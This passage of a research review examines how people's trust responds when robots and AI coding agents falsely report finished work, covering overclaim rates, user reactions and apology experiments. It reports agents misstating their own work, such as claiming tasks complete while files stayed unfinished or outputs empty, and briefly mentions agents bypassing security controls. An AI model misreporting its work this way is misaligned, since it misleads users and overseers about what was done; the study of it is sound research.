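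The 2021 paper describes the design but contains no results. A follow-up, *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022), describes a more realistic version set in an office, where the robot collects fire extinguishers, fires or "life potions". About 100 people had played the original game online by then. Trivedi and colleagues report preliminary results in which the moral violation had a significant effect on trust. They give no figures and don't say how the effect compared with that of a performance violation, so the result doesn't show which violation reduces trust more.

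Khavas and colleagues also cite a 2018 report by Clark at the Naval Postgraduate School, which concluded that integrity violations by automated systems reduced trust more than competence violations. However, a larger loss of trust doesn't prove that people are judging the machine morally, because some ordinary errors also damage trust more than others. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots can recover from failures, cites research in which failures of logic often damaged trust more than other kinds of failure, and a robot can reason badly without being dishonest.

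Kox and colleagues criticize experiments in which robots act selfishly, because real robots aren't greedy and gain nothing from points. A player who sees a robot collect pink triangles could reasonably conclude that a programmer gave it the wrong goal. The same applies to an AI agent that overclaims. Unlike an employee who might earn a bonus, the agent gains nothing from saying "all done," but the company that provides it might gain a satisfied customer.

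### Lies by machines and the people behind them

George Mason University's *Psychology PhD student looks at deception and human-robot interactions* describes an experiment by Rosero, Kelly and Phillips. Almost 500 people considered scenarios in which a robot deceived someone, and rated how deceptive the lie was and whether they approved of it. According to PsyPost, people found it acceptable for a robot to lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not to lie about its own capabilities. They usually blamed third parties, such as the developers, for the lies they found unacceptable.

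These answers suggest that people can hold a machine's behavior to a standard of honesty without holding the machine responsible for meeting it. They might consider a false "all done" wrong and blame the developer, just as they would blame the manufacturer for a misleading food label. The moral reading and the developer reading are therefore compatible, at least for some users.

People also seem to distinguish between lies by machines much as they do between lies by people. Rogers (2024), in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, notes that people lie to help others as well as themselves, and that a robot designed to learn social skills from people may learn to do the same. An overclaim is closer to a lie about the robot's own capabilities, because it misrepresents what the system managed to do. It would rarely count as a kind lie, because the user suffers the consequences.

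The participants in Rosero and colleagues' study judged short scenarios in which other people were lied to. Someone who has just lost an afternoon's work to a false report might blame the agent first and think about the developer later, or not at all. When Echo broke its promise to its opponents, they often retaliated against it, but they had no way to retaliate against its programmers.

### Measures that could tell the explanations apart

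Users are likely to check more files and report less trust whichever explanation they believe, but the explanations predict differences in some of their other reactions.

| Measure after a discovered overclaim | If users judge the agent dishonest | If users see a malfunction | If users blame the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the agent's honesty | Falls | Changes little | May fall, but the company's rating falls more |
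| Trust after a credible repair of the reporting software | Recovers little | Largely recovers | Depends on whether users believe the company |
| Trust in another product from the same company | Changes little | Falls only if it shares the fault | Falls |
| Willingness to give something up to punish someone | Directed at the agent | Low | Directed at the company |

Some of these measures already exist. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used a questionnaire that scores trust in a robot's performance separately from moral trust in it. After a small humanoid robot violated people's trust, moral trust fell significantly (*p* = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (*p* = 0.07). This suggests that people can answer moral questions about a robot without just repeating their opinion of its performance. But 0.07 is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the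 results don't show that moral trust fell by more than performance trust.

Sebo and colleagues' experiment shows why ratings of honesty need follow-up questions. Participants tended to agree that Echo had lied even when it said it had hit the wrong button. An experimenter would therefore have to ask users who say an agent lied what they mean, for example whether they think it had information showing that the files were unfinished, and whether it could have reported that. Someone who answers no to both is probably using "lied" to mean "was wrong".

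None of these experiments used a false report of success as the violation. The nearest case is Echo's denial, a false statement about what it had just done, but participants had watched it happen, so the denial couldn't hide anything from them. TED's messages followed failures that participants already knew about, and the partner in the military game gave an explanation only after the explosion. A user who reads a false "all done" believes the job is finished and may rely on it before discovering the truth. That delay could make the user angrier or make the failure harder to connect to the report.

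Participants in the experiments also learned why the machine had failed, either from its own words or from the rules of the game, while the user of an AI agent usually has to guess. To test how much the explanation matters, an experimenter could give everyone the same false "all done" and the same two unfinished files, and vary only the log they see afterward. One group's log would show that the agent had checked the files but a faulty tool had listed them as finished. Another's would show that the agent had recorded both failures and left them out of its report. A third's would show that the company had instructed the agent to report every job as complete.

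If users treat a false report like any other malfunction, the three groups should lose about the same amount of trust once they know how likely each fault is to recur. If users hold the agent to standards of honesty, trust in the agent should fall most in the group whose log shows that the agent recorded the failures and left them out of its report. The group that sees the company's instruction would show whether users excuse an agent for following orders, as some of TED's users may have done.

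## False success reports in everyday use of AI agents

In the experiments with Echo, TED and the military scout, researchers decided how the machine would fail and how it would explain itself. Most evidence about overclaiming by AI agents comes from everyday use, recorded in saved conversations, forum posts and a survey. These sources show how often agents make false claims and how users respond. But nobody randomly assigned users to a candid or an overclaiming agent, so it is hard to separate the effect of a false report from that of the failure it hid.

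### How often agents overclaim

Yang and colleagues found that 37.24% of coding agents' reports contained a false or unsupported claim. They picked sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, took one report from each, and compared its claims with the record of what the agent had done up to that point. They didn't rely on user complaints, so the figure includes claims that nobody had noticed were false or unsupported.

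Of the 162 reports with at least one false claim, 100 had two or more. In the witness experiments, people who learned of one confident mistake doubted the rest of the testimony. A programmer who finds one false claim in an agent's report would often be right to doubt the rest of it too.

Most individual claims were still sound. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues give for an automated detector imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in its test, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful. The unfaithful claims range from a miscounted list to a fix that never reached a website's users. The programmers had chosen to publish their logs, and Yang and colleagues caution that the rate may differ elsewhere.

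*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate with a narrower definition. The researchers had coding agents build new AI agents and improve existing ones, then checked the coding agents' final reports against the record of the work. The record contradicted 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones, about 15% overall.

All nine of these reports claimed the work was complete. The record didn't contradict any report that admitted partial failure. If that pattern holds more widely, users can trust admissions of failure and check only claims of completion. But the pattern comes from only 61 reports, and a report that admits one failure could omit another without contradicting the record.

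An accurate report can also mislead the user. Wang and colleagues let the coding agents practice on a few example cases, then tested the finished products on new ones. In eleven attempts to build a new agent, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the practice cases, but those products averaged 9.9 on the new ones. A report that gave the practice score would have been accurate, but a user who took it as a sign that the product worked would have been wrong.

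In another set of tasks, coding agents added features to existing AI agents, and some of the modified agents also overclaimed. In 13 of the 33 attempts that produced something to test, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One documentation agent reported that its run was complete although four of its five required kinds of output were empty.

### How overclaims come to light

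*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers only problems that developers objected to. The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat, for places where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Only breaking instructions (38.33%) and misreading requests (26.95%) were more common.

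That is about 18 challenged misreports per 100 sessions. In the random sample from SWE-chat, 37 of every 100 reports contained an unfaithful claim, and a session can contain several reports. Developers therefore seem to leave many false claims unchallenged. They may not notice the claims, may not care, or may fix the problem without telling the agent. The comparison is rough because SWE-chat supplied only about 28% of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

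Misreports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so misreports did not necessarily become more frequent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 messages once led to 100 episodes, 20 of them misreports, and now lead to 60 episodes, 15 of them misreports. The share has risen from 20% to 25%, but the number of misreports has fallen.

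The growth may also reflect a change in how people use agents. Misreports made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs, and 20.36% in sessions inside a code editor. Command-line sessions became more common later in the period, which would raise the overall share even if the share within each type of session stayed the same. It did rise slightly within each type, but the trend was not statistically significant.

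Agents seldom corrected themselves. Among the 1,504 episodes of all kinds in which Tang and colleagues could see a resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% and unprompted in 2.99%. In the rest, the developer took over. Users therefore probably can't rely on an agent to withdraw a false claim of success unprompted, although the logs may miss some quiet corrections.

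The cause of a false report was often unclear even from the full conversation. When the language model labeled the causes of misreports, 48.17% of its labels were "cannot determine". Users who discover an overclaim often can't tell what caused it either.

Software could catch some false claims before the user relies on them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The language model used in the detector found only 60% of them when simply asked to look for them. They haven't tested whether people make better decisions with the detector, and a user who trusts it might stop looking for the claims it misses.

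### The claims that users catch

To learn what users object to, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of the misreports that Tang and colleagues had labeled. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. For 339 of these claims, they had enough of the record to determine what was wrong.

| What was wrong with the claim | Share of claims | Example |
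|---|---|---|
| It overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still asked for 100 results |
| It misreported something the agent had done or seen | 13.3% | A report put the number of pending tasks at 14 when there were ten |
| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent claimed that a program didn't print its completion message during trial runs, and the user produced a trial run that did |
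| It attached evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% | A report described a website fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one fault.

In the largest group of overstated success claims, 110 in total, the agent said it had finished everything when part of the job was missing, as in the ten-file case. In another 71, it promised that software would work under conditions the software couldn't handle, and in 56 it treated a small success as proof of a bigger one.

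In one case of the last kind, an agent tried to fix a plugin that kept freezing a program. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the rest of the program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the program should now start normally, but it froze again when the user tried it.

The word "should" might have let the agent deny having claimed success, as with the vaguer reports discussed earlier. The user still found the fault, because starting the program was a quick and decisive test. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have been more candid by reporting that the plugin had passed a test in isolation and that nobody had yet checked it in the real program. They don't know how users would react to such a report.

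Many overclaims were hard to spot because the agent had done real work. One agent combined two versions of some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place. Looking at the code or rerunning the tests would not have revealed the mistake, and the user noticed it only because the page for the proposed change still showed a conflict.

The 339 claims probably overrepresent mistakes that are easy to notice. Users can see at once that a search still returns 100 results, but they may not challenge a faulty explanation for months. A claim also counted only if the agent admitted the problem, so the set leaves out cases where it kept insisting it was right.

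### What happens after a challenge

Yang and colleagues followed 286 challenged reports until the user and the agent had stopped dealing with the problem.

| Effort after the false report | Average | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Actions by the agent, such as running a command | 35.19 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The typical case took less than six minutes of the agent's working time, and a few long cases raised the average. This measure excludes the time between the agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user might have been reading the report, testing the software or doing something unrelated. It also excludes any work the user had built on the false claim before discovering it was false.

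In another way, the figures overstate the harm from the false report. They include the time the agent spent finishing or repairing the work, which it would have needed even if it had admitted the failure. An honest report would have saved the user only the work of finding the failure and pointing it out.

The same logs might allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could match overclaims with reports on similar jobs in which an agent admitted that part of the work had failed, then compare how long each took to put right. Yang and colleagues didn't do this, so their figure of 12.71 minutes is the time it takes to deal with a failure reported as a success, rather than the extra time caused by the false report.

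The researchers also measured how users felt. They had a language model label the emotion in 849 messages that users wrote while dealing with false reports and in 849 random messages from other sessions, then reviewed the labels.

| Messages | Share expressing dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| First challenges to a false report | 74% |
| Later messages about the same problem | 30.71% |
| All messages about false reports | 40.28% |
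| Random messages from other sessions | 17.90% |

The figure for first challenges follows from the other counts. It is unsurprising because a message had to object to something to count as a challenge. The later messages are more informative because they show that users remained unhappier than usual after complaining to the agent.

But these users may have been unhappy with the software rather than the report. After the agent said it had changed the faulty part of a program, one user rebuilt the program and replied that it was "broken still". Another reported that a check was "still failing" after several attempted repairs. Neither user accused the agent of lying in these messages. The random messages came from sessions at every stage, including ones where everything worked, so some of the gap would probably have remained even if the agents had reported every failure truthfully.

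Like the students in the military game, these users may have thought about competence before honesty. The labels recorded only emotions such as dissatisfaction, so they can't show how many users distrusted the agent's later reports.

Both users kept working with the agent. The first described exactly what they had tested, and the second offered to move the session to a Windows computer so that the agent could reproduce the error. However, someone who gives up leaves no later messages. Yang and colleagues also note that the collection may be missing abandoned work, because it includes only logs that developers saved with their code. Conversations like these are therefore better evidence of how people repair a failure than of how many give up.

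### What users remember and fear

*Babysitting AI Agents* adds users' own accounts, drawn from 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, the researchers found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a job in a way the user hadn't expected and sorted them into 23 types.

In 679 of these descriptions, or 10.3%, the agent gave a false account of what it had done. *Babysitting AI Agents* calls this execution misrepresentation, and it was the fourth most common type. The most common, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. These shares show what people post about, which may be quite different from what happens to them. People may be more likely to post about a problem that frustrated them for an afternoon than about a small false claim that took a minute to fix.

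The researchers then surveyed 73 people who used agents often, nearly half of them software engineers. Each person considered five of the failure types, so only 14 to 17 people rated each type. For each type, they read a definition and a short scenario and said whether the same thing had happened to them. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again.

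A failure's frequency on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it. Unprompted memory was also a poor guide to what participants had experienced. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure of this sort. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology at that stage, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said it had happened to them. A survey that only asked users whether an agent had ever misled them would probably miss many cases.

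Participants considered some failures much more serious than others.

| What the agent did | Average seriousness |
|---|---|
| Bypassed a security control | 4.24 |
| Exposed private information | 4.14 |
| Stopped before the job was finished | 2.35 |
| Asked for permission it didn't need | 1.93 |
| Misstated which tools it had | 1.83 |

They generally thought more serious failures would be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). False accounts of the agent's work were both more serious and harder to notice than average. This makes sense for an overclaim, because a failure it hides can do damage for longer.

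One of the three scenarios for stopping early also involved a false report. An agent announced that it had finished moving a website to a mobile app, but the user opened the app and found that core features were missing. The low rating for stopping early therefore doesn't clearly show that people mind unfinished work less than false reports. Participants may have found this overclaim less serious because it was easy to catch.

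The lowest-rated type of failure includes something close to a false admission. In one scenario, an agent said it couldn't create calendar events, although it had done so the week before, and then created the event a few messages later. The user lost a little time but never wrongly believed the meeting was booked. People may more easily forgive a system that wrongly says it can't do something than one that wrongly says it has, though the rating also covers agents that claimed to have tools they lacked.

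### Checking more and delegating again

Participants also wrote down what they had done, or would do, after each failure. Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term response overall, at 36%. When an agent went beyond its authority, people tended to restrict what it could do without asking. When it misrepresented something, or met a target without doing the real job, they tended to check its work by hand.

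Checking the agent's work is a sensible response to a false report because the other two remedies don't solve the problem. A user can tell an agent to report every failure, but the next report won't show whether it did. Limiting the agent's access to files doesn't make its reports about those files more accurate.

A language model used real posts to write a scenario illustrating how far a user's checking can spread after false reports. It does not describe a single person's experience. In the scenario, an agent claims to have created one document and updated three others. The new document is empty and the other three are unchanged, and the user then checks every other success message from the session.

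One participant described a similar change after an agent altered more code than it should have. The participant undid everything, made the fix by hand, and from then on reviewed each change "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". Yet they rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again. This fits the idea that people can trust an agent's work and its reports to different degrees.

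*Babysitting AI Agents* names only security violations, and not false reports, as a significant deterrent to delegating. Participants' willingness to delegate averaged 2.14 out of 5 for security violations, where 3 meant neither likely nor unlikely. However, the survey had so few ratings of each type of problem that it could easily have missed a moderate effect from false reports.

People who thought a failure plausible but hadn't experienced it rated it 0.60 points more serious than people who had, and were 0.87 points less willing to delegate afterward. The survey pooled all 23 types of failure for this comparison, so the difference may not be the same for false reports. Still, it is a reason for caution about studies in which people judge a machine's deception from a written scenario, such as the one by Rosero and colleagues. People may predict that they would abandon a deceptive agent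 but, when one deceives them, check the files themselves and keep using it.

Experienced users' tolerance may reflect who took the survey and which failures they noticed. The survey recruited people who already used agents heavily, most of them many times a day. Anyone who had given up on agents after a false report was unlikely to take part. Participants could also report only the failures they had noticed, which were perhaps the less damaging ones.

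Continued use doesn't necessarily mean that an agent saves time, either. One Reddit user described supervising most of an agent's actions because it often strayed from their instructions, even though the whole process took several times longer than doing the job alone. A company that tracked only how often people used the agent would count this person as a loyal customer.

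## What apologies, explanations, denials and promises repair

Many heavy users of AI agents keep delegating after a false report but check the work more closely. The agent's reply when they object might win back some of their trust. An agent that said "all done" with two files unfinished can apologize, explain what went wrong, promise to do better or insist that the files are fine. Researchers call these responses trust repair and usually count one as successful if it raises trust again, but the user benefits only if the agent deserves the extra trust.

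### The parts of an admission

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) divides an apology into up to six parts: regret, an explanation of the cause, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that the failure will not happen again and a request for forgiveness. Each part except the request for forgiveness could give the user different information about the agent's next job.

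| Part | What the agent might write | What the user learns about the next job |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | "I'm sorry" | Nothing directly |
| Responsibility | "I marked both files as done without checking them" | Other files marked "done" may be unfinished too |
| Cause | "Both files were locked" | Other locked files will probably fail |
| Remedy | "I've now updated both files and reopened them to check" | Little, unless the agent will also check its work next time |
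| Promise | "From now on I'll reopen every file before I report" | What the agent should do, if it keeps its word |

Knowing the cause of a failure can save the most work. Suppose the next job has 50 files and five are locked. A user who knows that the agent fails on locked files can check those five instead of all 50. This user trusts the agent less with locked files and more with the others, so their overall rating of it might not change. A questionnaire that measures only overall trust would then miss the benefit.

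Regret conveys the least information, because an agent can write "I'm sorry" whether or not anything has changed, but it may still affect how people feel. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research in which people liked robots more if they apologized, and thought them more capable if they also offered a plan to fix the error. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* lists four steps that may help restore trust, none of which is expressing regret or making a promise: acknowledging the violation, finding its cause and admitting fault, admitting that it did damage, and accepting responsibility for the consequences.

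### The average effect

People's trust often recovers partly on its own, so researchers need a comparison group that gets no message to measure what a message adds. The experiment with the taxi dispatcher TED had no such group. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, then both at the University of Michigan, combined the results of 22 robot experiments that included a no-message group, with 3,763 participants in total.

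*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best but that the overall effect was small. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Both can be true because a sample of thousands can reveal a difference that nobody would notice in everyday use. A common benchmark for a small effect is 0.2 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who got an apology would have about a 56% chance of trusting the robot more than a randomly chosen person who didn't, compared with 50% if apologies had no effect.

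A small average effect could mean that repair barely helps anyone, or that it helps in some situations and fails in others. Results do differ between experiments. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviewed earlier research on robots and counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not.

### A wrong "all clear"

The experiment by Kox and colleagues shows how much trust can return without any message. Participants watched videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone searching two abandoned buildings. In each building, a different drone scouted ahead and reported whether the next floor was safe. On the second floor, the drone reported no danger, but the searcher then found a thief or a smoking bomb that turned out to be defective. Half of the participants then heard the drone blame a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection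 and apologize for putting them in danger. The other half heard no explanation or apology.

Among 64 civilians, average trust on a six-point scale fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the false all clear. It then rose by 0.80 points in the group that heard the apology and by 0.34 in the group that didn't. The apology seems to have added about 0.46 points, or roughly a quarter of the original drop. Kox and colleagues suggest that trust recovered without an apology because nothing else went wrong in the meantime.

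The drone may not have deserved the extra trust. Nobody had repaired the camera, so the explanation gave participants a reason to doubt the drone's next report. They may have trusted it more because they assumed that a drone able to identify its own fault would notice it next time, or because it expressed regret. Every apology included both the explanation and the regret, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

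Kox and colleagues repeated the experiment with 65 soldiers and found no significant benefit from apologizing. In a debriefing, a few soldiers said that colleagues often admit "I was wrong" but rarely say "I am sorry", so the regret may have sounded out of place to them even if the explanation was useful. However, the researchers analyzed soldiers and civilians separately, and a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in the other doesn't prove that the two groups react differently.

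### Repeated mistakes

In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, reported in *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), a robot co-worker made several mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. According to *Robot* (2023), a press release from the University of Michigan School of Information, the experiment had 240 participants and the robot made three mistakes.

None of the four responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well, but not its perceived ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective response.

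The robot kept making mistakes, so participants had good reason to keep their ratings of its ability low. A message that restored their full confidence in its skill would have misled them. Esterwood advises in the press release that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair trust. Robert adds that people who have lost trust in a robot may work around it, which can lower their performance.

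*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) similarly found that when a robot responded to its errors with facial expressions and sounds, participants felt better about the interaction but only partly regained their belief that the robot was reliable. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct the error than about its expressions. Participants became less willing to give the robot more work after as few as two errors. They were students in a laboratory, so people whose jobs depend on a robot might react more strongly.

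These results suggest that an AI agent's apology may convince users that the agent or its developers mean well, without convincing them that its future work will be correct.

### Who believes a machine's apology

Some people may find a machine's apology more believable than others do. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) describes another experiment, in which 400 people recruited online checked boxes that a virtual warehouse robot picked for them. They compared the serial number on each box with the number on a screen, gaining a point for each correct decision and losing one for each mistake. The robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten.

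Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot was of conscious experience, such as feeling emotions. Esterwood and Robert then tested whether these ratings predicted how trust changed after each mistake. The last column of the table shows the difference in trust associated with a rating one point higher. A positive number means that people who gave higher ratings lost less trust.

| Response | What the robot said | Difference per extra point of experience |
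|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time" | +0.44 |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong" | +0.32 |
| Silence | Nothing | +0.15 |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | −0.01 |

People who attribute feelings to robots may be more forgiving even when the robot says nothing, so the result for each response should be compared with the result for silence. Only the result for apologies differed significantly. That fits the idea that an apology works through perceived sincerity, since someone who thinks a robot can't feel anything has no reason to believe it is sorry. But participants weren't assigned their beliefs about the robot, and those who saw it as conscious may have differed from the others in many other ways.

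*The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denying a mistake could repair trust in a robot, as could justifying it or promising to do better, even though the denial was an overclaim that participants could disprove by looking at the screen. *WSM-Aware HRI*, however, cites research in which denials sometimes did worse than no repair at all. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, participants felt more discomfort after a denial than after an apology or compensation.

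If apologies work better on people who think a machine has feelings, a company could make its product's apologies more effective by designing the product to seem conscious. Esterwood and Robert warn that this could be deceptive. They also point out that an effective apology from a robot that can't improve will lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. The warehouse robot, for example, was right 70% of the time whether or not it apologized.

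### Broken promises

A promise is a claim about the future, so a later failure can prove it false. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) tested this online with a robot whose words repeatedly didn't match its nonverbal signals. Participants lost significantly more trust when the robot broke a promise than when it had given a general apology.

An agent that promises not to fail again will probably break the promise, even if it is fairly reliable. Suppose it gets each file right 80% of the time, failures are independent, and the next job has ten files. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it would break the promise in about 89% of such jobs. If it improved to 98% per file, it would still break the promise in about 18% of them.

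A promise about reporting is easier to keep. An agent that promises to name every file it couldn't update can keep its word even if several files fail, and the user can check by opening some of the files marked "done". This promise also addresses the fault in the original report. Users might still dismiss it as another claim from a system that has misled them, especially if nothing about the system has changed. An agent without memory between sessions can't keep even this promise in later sessions unless someone adds it to its instructions.

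The wording of a promise may also affect whether people think it has been broken. The warehouse robot promised to get the right box "next time", and the next box was always right. Its next mistake came two boxes later. Some participants may have thought it had kept its word, while others may have expected a lasting improvement.

### Internal and external blame

An agent that explains a failure can blame itself or something outside its control, and researchers have found advantages for both. In the experiments that *WSM-Aware HRI* reviews, apologies in which the machine took the blame worked better than denials. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that blamed one of its own modules preserved more trust than one that shifted the blame. They also cite Kim and Song, who found that humanlike agents restored more trust when they blamed themselves, while machinelike agents did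 better when they blamed their circumstances.

In an experiment by Bai and Chen, an explanation that blamed external factors worked best. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task and gave different reasons for doing so. Blaming external factors also repaired trust most there, and giving a reason that reflected badly on the robot's integrity repaired it least.

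The results may conflict partly because an external cause can be a fact or an excuse. If another program had locked the two files, the agent should name it so the user can close it before the next job. If the agent skipped the files and then blamed a lock, it has overclaimed a second time, and the user will waste time looking for a lock that never existed. A company that chose between the two explanations by their effect on ratings might pick the wrong one, because ratings taken straight after the message don't show whether the explanation was true.

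### Before, during and after the failure

An agent can also admit that it might be wrong before anyone knows whether it is. Kox and colleagues tested this in the same house searches. One of the two drones said the second floor was clear "with 70% certainty", while the other said only that it was clear. Both were wrong, as participants discovered when they came across the thief or the bomb, so the second drone had claimed more certainty than its evidence supported.

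After the first floor, civilians trusted the drone that stated its uncertainty as a percentage about as much as the other drone. It had correctly warned of danger there with 80% certainty. After the false all clear, they trusted it 0.43 points more than the other, a difference nearly as large as the apology's effect. Soldiers also trusted the drone that gave percentages slightly more overall (3.54 against 3.35), but their trust in it didn't fall significantly less after the mistake. Every participant encountered both kinds of drone, so the comparison may have drawn attention to the percentages.

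Webb and colleagues tested an explanation given during the event that damaged trust. In their firefighting game, 38 people searched a burning building with a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help. It told half the players "I'm busy" and told the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate. It came back 30 seconds later in both versions. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at several points.

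| What the robot said | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Someone needed help to evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation made little difference right after the refusal. But by the end of the game, players who had heard it had regained nearly all the trust they had lost, while the others had regained about half. A study that measured trust only right after the refusal would have found almost no benefit.

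The explanation looks less helpful on a longer questionnaire that players answered before and after the game. Scores fell by 5.8 points among players who heard the explanation and by 6.4 among those who didn't. Webb and colleagues treat only the second fall as meaningful, because only that one was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The robot also had an excellent reason for refusing. An agent that skipped two files by mistake has no such reason to give, so its explanation may help less.

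A robot can also wait to attempt a repair until it next needs the person's trust. Webb and colleagues cite a simulated evacuation by Robinette and colleagues in which the timing of the repair affected how many people followed the robot out of the building. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one measured what people did.

Volunteering a problem is better evidence of honesty than admitting it after a challenge. Lawyers sometimes reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. An agent does something similar when it reports "eight done, two failed" before the user has opened the files. Once the user has pointed to an unfinished file, they learn little from the agent's agreement. Coding agents usually fix a problem after the developer objects but rarely do so unprompted, so an admission after a challenge hardly distinguishes an honest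 reporter from a careless one.

Volunteering a correction could count for much more. In the earlier worked example, discovering an overclaim lowered the chance that the agent was an honest reporter from 90% to 37.5%. Suppose that honest reporters notice and withdraw half of their false success reports before the user finds out, while careless reporters withdraw only 5%. If the agent writes "Correction: two of those files aren't updated", the chance that it is an honest reporter is

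(0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86

The user should then trust its reports almost as much as before the job. If both kinds of reporter admit the problem whenever a user challenges them, the chance stays at 37.5% after the admission. These rates are invented, and people may not reason this way.

The closest evidence comes from *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), a study of robots that failed while working with people. Participants rated robots that showed full or partial awareness of their failures higher than robots that showed none, especially when the robot had failed at grasping or planning. This suggests that people value a machine that notices its own mistakes. But an agent that confesses only when challenged also shows awareness, so comparing awareness with no awareness doesn't establish whether people prefer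 an agent that confesses sooner.

### Apologies from chatbots

Most of these experiments used robots, many of which existed only in a video or a game. Ashktorab and colleagues studied apologies from chatbots based on language models, which make different kinds of mistakes. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot giving the wrong time for a booking, suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, or citing an article that didn't exist.

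Participants then chose between two apologies. A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and a correction. An explanatory apology added the cause, such as a missed time-zone difference, and an empathic one acknowledged how the mistake might have affected Alice. The corrections were identical, so only the wording before them differed.

Participants generally preferred explanations. But they favored the empathic apology after the biased career advice, because it acknowledged the emotional impact, and had no clear preference after the invented article.

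These choices show which apology people would rather read, but not whether any apology restored trust or whether a correction alone would have done just as well. The correction always succeeded and Alice always thanked the chatbot. People might react very differently to an agent that apologizes and then delivers another broken file.

Beliefs about chatbots may limit what an apology can do. Participants rated chatbots only 2.39 out of 7 for having human qualities such as emotions and intentions, and about two thirds of the written explanations stressed that chatbots lack such qualities. If the warehouse results apply to chatbots, expressions of regret will do little to repair trust among people with these beliefs. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* cites research in which humanlike features made a chatbot seem more honest and customers more willing to forgive it. Such features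 could therefore make users more willing to forgive an agent without making its reports more accurate.

Of the three errors, the invented article comes closest to a false "all done", because the chatbot presented something as finished and real when it wasn't. Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after this error than after the wrong booking time. That seems reasonable, since an invented source casts doubt on every other source the chatbot provides, while missing a time zone is a more specific mistake.

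The chatbot's explanatory apology for the error was accurate but not reassuring. It said it makes mistakes because it produces answers from patterns in its training data "without realtime verification". It then recommended a second article without saying that it had checked that one. Anyone who took the explanation seriously would have looked up the second article before using it, but in the script Alice accepts it immediately and thanks the chatbot.

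## How trust changes over repeated use

An apology follows a single failure, but someone who uses an agent every day reads many reports, and their trust changes a little each time they learn how a task turned out. Admitting failures helps an agent over time only if these changes eventually lead users to trust it more than an agent that hides its failures.

### A running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally of successes and failures. The user starts with two numbers, α for success and β for failure, which represent their expectations. Each success adds a weight *s* to α, and each failure adds a weight *f* to β. The two numbers define a Beta distribution, which is a probability curve between 0 and 1, and trust is its average:

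trust = α / (α + β)
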